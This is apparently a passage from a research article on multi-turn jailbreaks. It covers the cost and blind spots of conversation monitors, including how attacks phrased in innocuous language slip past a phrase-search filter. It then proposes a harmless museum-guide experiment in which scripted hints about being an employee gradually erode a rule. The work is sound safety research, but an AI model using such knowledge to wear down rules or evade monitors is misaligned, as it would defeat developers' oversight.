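Rescoring the whole conversation after every turn can take a lot of compute. For 24 turns of 256 tokens each, the monitor processes 76,800 tokens, compared with 6,144 if it processes each turn once. Storing earlier computations can avoid much of the repetition. Hu and colleagues reduce the computation by encoding each turn separately and then comparing the results, but their model keeps only the latest 24 turns.

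Running a simple monitor first, and a capable language model only on the conversations it flags, takes less compute. In the example with 100,000 conversations, Corll's formula would flag about 1,300. If Claude Opus 4.7 then performed as it did in Hu and colleagues' test, and its errors were independent of the formula's, about 71 attacks and 70 harmless conversations would remain. About half of the final alarms would be correct, instead of 7%. But an attack in innocuous language would probably never reach the language model, because the phrase search would not flag it.

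## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Most studies so far have measured how often attacks succeed, and their results usually fit more than one explanation. The experiment proposed here could distinguish between five of these explanations without using any harmful content. No published study appears to have carried it out.

### A harmless rule to break

The experiment uses breaking a neutral rule as a stand-in for unsafe behavior. A system prompt sets up a language model as a museum guide. Museum employees may ask it anything, but it must decline questions about birds from everyone else. The user is always a visitor, so any answer about birds is a failure. The user's messages contain hints that the user is an employee, such as a mention of the staff entrance or a shift that starts at nine.

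These messages are literally evidence, because they bear on a definite question. In most jailbreaks, it is much less clear what the evidence is about. Results from questions about birds might not carry over to harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse. Repeating the experiment with harmless requests that sound risky would bring trained refusals into the test.

The five candidate models make different assumptions about what happens at each turn:

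| Model | What happens at turn t |
|---|---|
| Repeated independent chances | The language model answers with the same probability h at every turn |
| Additive evidence with graded readout | L(t) = L(t−1) + v, and it answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(−L)) |
| Diffusion to a bound | X(t) = X(t−1) + v + noise, and it answers from the turn when X reaches b |
| Diffusion with leak | X(t) = (1 − λ)X(t−1) + v + noise, with the same bound |
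| Sudden switch of state | It treats the user as a visitor until, with probability k per turn, it starts to treat the user as an employee |

L is the log-odds of answering, and λ is the share of the evidence lost each turn. The drift v and the distance b have the same meanings as before, and X starts at zero.

The scripts need about 40 messages because a leak is hard to see before the total levels off. If 10% of the evidence disappears each turn, the total reaches 88% of its final level after 20 turns and 99% after 40.

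### Selective influence

Each parameter needs its own manipulation, which should change that parameter and no other. Psychologists call this selective influence. The idea comes from Saul Sternberg, who treated a response time as the sum of the durations of several mental processes. As *Noncontextuality with marginal selectivity in reconstructing mental architectures* recounts, Sternberg argued that nobody can test such a sum without assuming that some factors affect only one of the durations. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* applies the same rule to the diffusion model with the pairing that Ratcliff and McKoon found, in which difficulty should change only the drift and instructions to hurry should change only the bound.

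The proposed experiment varies three things, each at three levels, which gives 27 combinations:

- For the starting point, the system prompt states that 1 in 100, 1 in 20 or 1 in 5 users are employees. The corresponding log-odds are −4.6, −2.9 and −1.4.
- For the drift, the hints are weak, medium or strong. The researchers rate each hint beforehand by how far it moves the language model's log-odds when it appears alone.
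- For the bound, the system prompt sets a penalty of 1, 5 or 20 points for wrongly refusing an employee. Wrongly answering a visitor always costs 20 points. To lose as few points as possible on average, the language model should answer once the log-odds that the user is an employee exceed ln(20/penalty), which is 3.0, 1.4 or 0.

Asking the language model a second question, whether the user is an employee, can distinguish a lower starting point from a higher bound, which failure times and answers to the first question cannot. The penalty should change whether the model answers the first question, but not what it infers about the user.

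| Manipulation | Parameter | Log-odds that the user is an employee | Willingness to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated share of employees | Starting point | Same shift at every turn | Changes |
| Strength of the hints | Drift | Steeper rise | Steeper rise |
| Penalty for a wrong refusal | Bound | No change | Changes |

This assumes that the stated inference drives the decision, which may not be true. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models a series of film ratings and asked what type of user had produced them and how that user would rate another film. Larger models generally identified the type better, but their predicted ratings were often further from those of an ideal Bayesian.

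Selective influence has a mixed record even in people. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) had 20 students judge moving dots and varied the difficulty, the emphasis on speed or accuracy, and how often each direction occurred. They gave 14 pairs of conditions to 17 teams of experts, who had to infer from the responses what differed within each pair. On average, 71% of the inferences were correct. When the students had been more cautious, many teams that used the diffusion model wrongly inferred a longer non-decision time as well as the extra caution, and teams that used a related model without moment-to-moment noise often wrongly inferred a change in drift.

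In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) tested five levels of time pressure and five of difficulty, with 5,000 trials per person. When they let every parameter vary, both manipulations changed all of them, and the fit was still imperfect. *Vision for the blind* describes several studies in which instructions to hurry lowered the estimated drift, but *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* found clear evidence against an effect on drift. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* discusses the suggestion that the apparent violations arise because drift changes during a decision. A model with changing drift fitted Dutilh and colleagues' data well.

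A language model that failed this check could therefore still be accumulating evidence. Passing would be more informative, especially with three levels of each manipulation. In Dutilh and colleagues' study, the teams mostly missed a bias when it had not measurably changed people's behavior, so a pilot should confirm that each manipulation changes the model's answers. Because no two teams analyzed the data in the same way, researchers testing the model should choose their analysis in advance and fit the data without knowing which condition is which.

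### Fixed scripts

The researchers write all the user messages in advance, so no attacker can adapt to the language model's replies. They draw each conversation's hints at random from a pool with a known average strength, and this random variation supplies the noise in the diffusion model. Because every hint has a rating, the additive model predicts the course of each conversation, not just the average.

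A fixed script controls the user's messages but not the language model's replies, which also become part of its input. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the user messages from 2,973 finished conversations about tasks such as coding and arithmetic, but replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Final performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was 0.069 with the short placeholder and 0.068 when they repeated it to match the length of the original replies, so a shorter history does not explain the gain.

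Each script should therefore run in two versions, one with a fixed acknowledgment after every hint and one in which the language model writes its own replies. The difference between them shows how much of any accumulation depends on the model's own words. In a similar comparison by Samanta and colleagues, models were less likely to find a participant in a social conflict at fault when they discussed it with a simulation of that participant than when they received the same facts with neutral acknowledgments. But the simulator also reworded the facts, which the proposed experiment avoids.

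### Measuring without changing the history

After every turn, the researchers make 100 copies of the conversation and ask the bird question in each. The original conversation continues without the question. They calculate the log-odds of a failure at that turn from the share of copies in which the model answers.

The experiment has to remove the copies because a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments about code, comments and meals after a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average.

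With 100 copies, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2 when half answer, about 0.5 when 5% do and about 1 when 1% do. If none answers, the researchers can say only that the probability is probably below 3%. The question about the user's identity needs fewer copies, because it can be multiple choice. Samanta and colleagues read the probability of each answer letter directly from the model's output and rotated the order of the options, which cancels any preference for a particular letter.

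Measurement should begin at the first turn. In Temkit's experiments, 5 earlier turns had the same effect as 50, so most of the change must have come within the first 5. Five one-sided turns also had the same effect wherever they appeared in a 50-turn history, which counts against a leak. But these were judgments about separate items, while the museum hints all bear on one question.

The researchers can also measure how long the model thinks in each copy. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) had only one result per model for each problem, and notes that studying when an individual model stops thinking requires repeated samples. One hundred copies of the same history provide those samples. Because the text grows every turn, the researchers also have to adjust for its length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) did this by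 removing the effect of prompt length from both people's response times and models' token counts before comparing them.

At 100 conversations per combination, the full design would need 10.8 million copies for the bird question alone. A sensible first run would use a small open-weight model, perhaps with copies at every turn up to the tenth and every fifth turn after that.

### What a failure does to later turns

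The copies show how likely a failure is, but no failure enters the original history. In a parallel set of conversations, the script therefore includes the bird question after every hint, and the replies stay in the history. These conversations show the turn at which the model first fails. The script continues after that failure to test whether the model goes back to declining.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of persistence on two sets of questions that models often refuse. After a refusal, three open-weight models refused the next question about 90% of the time. After an answer, they answered the next one about 70% of the time. These two percentages would add up to 100% if the previous reply made no difference, but their sum is nearly 160%. However, the paper placed similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two similar questions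 for the same reason without the first refusal causing the second.

Asking the same question at every turn removes that problem, and the copies allow a stronger test. At a turn where about half of them answer, the researchers keep ten copies that answered and ten that declined, and continue the script in all twenty. All twenty have the same history up to that reply, so any consistent difference afterward comes from the reply. If the bound is absorbing, the copies that answered will keep answering.

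### Equal log-odds by different routes

The decisive test brings conversations to the same log-odds by different routes and then treats them identically. Suppose the log-odds of answering start at −5:

| Route | Effect of each message | Log-odds reached |
|---|---|---|
| Few strong hints | +1.5, +1.5 | −2 |
| Many weak hints | +0.5 six times | −2 |
| Overshoot and return | +1.5 three times, then −1.5 | −2 |

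The message worth −1.5 suggests that the user is a visitor after all. The shorter routes start with neutral messages so that all three are the same length. Every conversation then gets the same ten further hints, and the researchers compare the log-odds and failures that follow.

If a single accumulated quantity determines the behavior, the three groups should fail equally often, regardless of how they reached −2. If they don't, no single total can explain the results, with or without a bound or a leak. The failure rates could differ if the language model gave less weight to new hints from a user whose earlier hints had contradicted each other.

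Equal futures would be consistent with all three accumulation models. They would not support independent chances, because hints have no effect in that model and so can't raise the log-odds to −2. If the bound is strict, nearly all copies decline until the total reaches it, so few conversations ever show intermediate log-odds. In that case the researchers should match conversations on the log-odds that the user is an employee.

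A variant with different system prompts tests for a leak. One conversation starts at −6 and gains 4 from hints, while another starts at −3 and gains 1, so both reach −2. Ten neutral messages follow. Without a leak, both stay at −2. If the hints lose 10% of their effect per turn while the system prompt keeps its full effect, the first conversation falls to −4.6 and the second to −2.7.

Matching on a noisy measurement can create a false difference. If most conversations on one route are really near −3, many that measure −2 do so by chance and will appear to fall back later. The researchers can avoid this by choosing conversations with one set of copies and checking the match with a fresh set. They also need to decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal. With 400 conversations per route and about half of them failing, the margin of error for the difference between two routes is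 about 7 percentage points, so 10 points would be a workable limit.

Reversing the evidence gives a related measure. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a numerical emotional state and measured the area between the state's path down and its path back up. The area was 0 for an agent without memory, 4.4 with simple persistence and 21.2 with the most inertia. The researchers built this memory into the agent, so the result shows only that the measure works.

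In the museum example, six hints worth +1 each would come before six messages worth −1 each. A plain sum returns to its starting value. With a leak of 20% per turn, the total reaches 3.7 after the hints and falls to −2.7 after the other messages, because the early hints have faded more than the later messages. After a sudden switch, the language model may keep treating the user as an employee.

### Fitting the models

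Before collecting any data, the researchers should simulate conversations from each of the five models with known parameters, then fit all five to every simulated set. This tests parameter recovery, which means that the fit returns roughly the values used in the simulation. For a diffusion with a distance of 6 and a drift of 0.5, 100 conversations that all run to failure would give standard errors of about 0.4 for the distance and 0.05 for the drift, small enough to tell a distance of 6 from one of 9.

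The simulations also show which models are easy to confuse. Independent chances and a sudden switch can produce the same pattern of first failures, so telling them apart requires data from the turns after the failure. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate the parameters of many variants of the diffusion model. Using such a network would make it faster to compare the variants.

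The models should be judged by how well they predict results they were not fitted to. Bigelow and colleagues predicted results at steering strengths close to those they had fitted. A harder test would fit the models to the first 10 turns of 18 combinations, then predict the later turns and the other 9 combinations. The models should predict how widely failures spread over the turns as well as their average.

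Drift may also change during a conversation. Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues (2024), in *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models*, had 14 people judge whether blue or orange pixels were more common. The difficulty changed every 8 or 16 trials, and the emphasis on speed or accuracy changed every 48. Their models, fitted only to the choices and response times, estimated drifts and bounds that closely followed these changes. The best-fitting versions allowed both gradual and abrupt shifts. In the museum, some scripts could switch from weak to strong hints at turn 20. If the estimated drift doesn't rise there, the researchers shouldn't trust other changes in the estimate.

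A drift that can change freely may also look like a leak or a switch. The test by Fudenberg and colleagues can check whether any diffusion with constant drift fits, whatever the shape of its bounds, but it requires two final outcomes. A separate version of the experiment would therefore let the language model answer, decline for good or wait for another message. Waiting needs a small penalty, because without one the models in Xue and colleagues' letter game nearly always waited for the last letter.

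Let p(t) be the probability of answering among decisions made at turn t, and let ℓ(t) be its log-odds. Fudenberg and colleagues define the imbalance of the choices as I(t) = (2p(t) − 1)ℓ(t). The drift and the bound then follow from the average imbalance Ī and the average decision time T:

drift = √(Ī / 2T)

bound(t) = ℓ(t) / (2 × drift)

For example, suppose 88% of the model's decisions at each turn are to answer, and it takes 3.05 turns on average to decide. The log-odds are then 2 and the imbalance is 1.52, so the drift is 0.5 and each bound is 2 units from the start.

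These formulas give values for almost any data, so the test is whether those values also predict the full distribution of decision times. If they don't, no diffusion of this kind fits. The averages alone can't rule one out, because some diffusion with constant bounds will always match them. As another check of selective influence, the estimated bound should be the same for weak and strong hints.

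The method assumes a start midway between symmetric bounds, so the system prompt should state that half of the users are employees, and both kinds of mistake should be equally serious. The hints should be weak enough that decisions usually take many turns, because the formulas treat time as continuous. A rejection would not show whether a leak, a changing drift or something else was responsible.

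### Predictions

In the table, the predictions for thinking length assume that close choices take longer, which none of the five models implies by itself.

| Measurement | Independent chances | Additive, graded readout | Diffusion to a bound | Diffusion with leak | Sudden switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that answer | Same at every turn | Rises smoothly | Almost none, then almost all | Almost none, then almost all if the total reaches the bound | Few, then most, within one turn |
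| Log-odds that the user is an employee | Unrelated to failures | Rise steadily | Rise steadily | Rise, then level off | Jump once |
| Hazard of a first failure | Flat | Rises until failure is nearly certain | Near zero, then rises and settles | Rises, then settles at a lower level | Flat if a switch is equally likely at every turn |
| After the first failure | Declines as often as before | Sometimes declines again | Keeps answering | Keeps answering | Keeps answering unless it switches back |
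| Effect of stronger hints | None | Faster rise | Earlier failures | Higher final level | Earlier switch |
| Thinking length, adjusted for text length | Constant | Longest when half the copies answer | Longest near the bound | Longest near the bound, and stays long if the total levels off there | Longest around the switch, if it changes at all |
| Equal log-odds, same system prompt | Test impossible | Equal futures | Equal futures | Equal futures | Unequal if only one conversation has switched |
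| Equal log-odds, different system prompts | Test impossible | Equal futures | Equal futures | Unequal futures | Unequal if only one conversation has switched |
| Six hints, then six messages against | No change | Returns to its start | Returns to its start unless it reached the bound | Ends below its start unless it reached the bound | Stays high after a switch |
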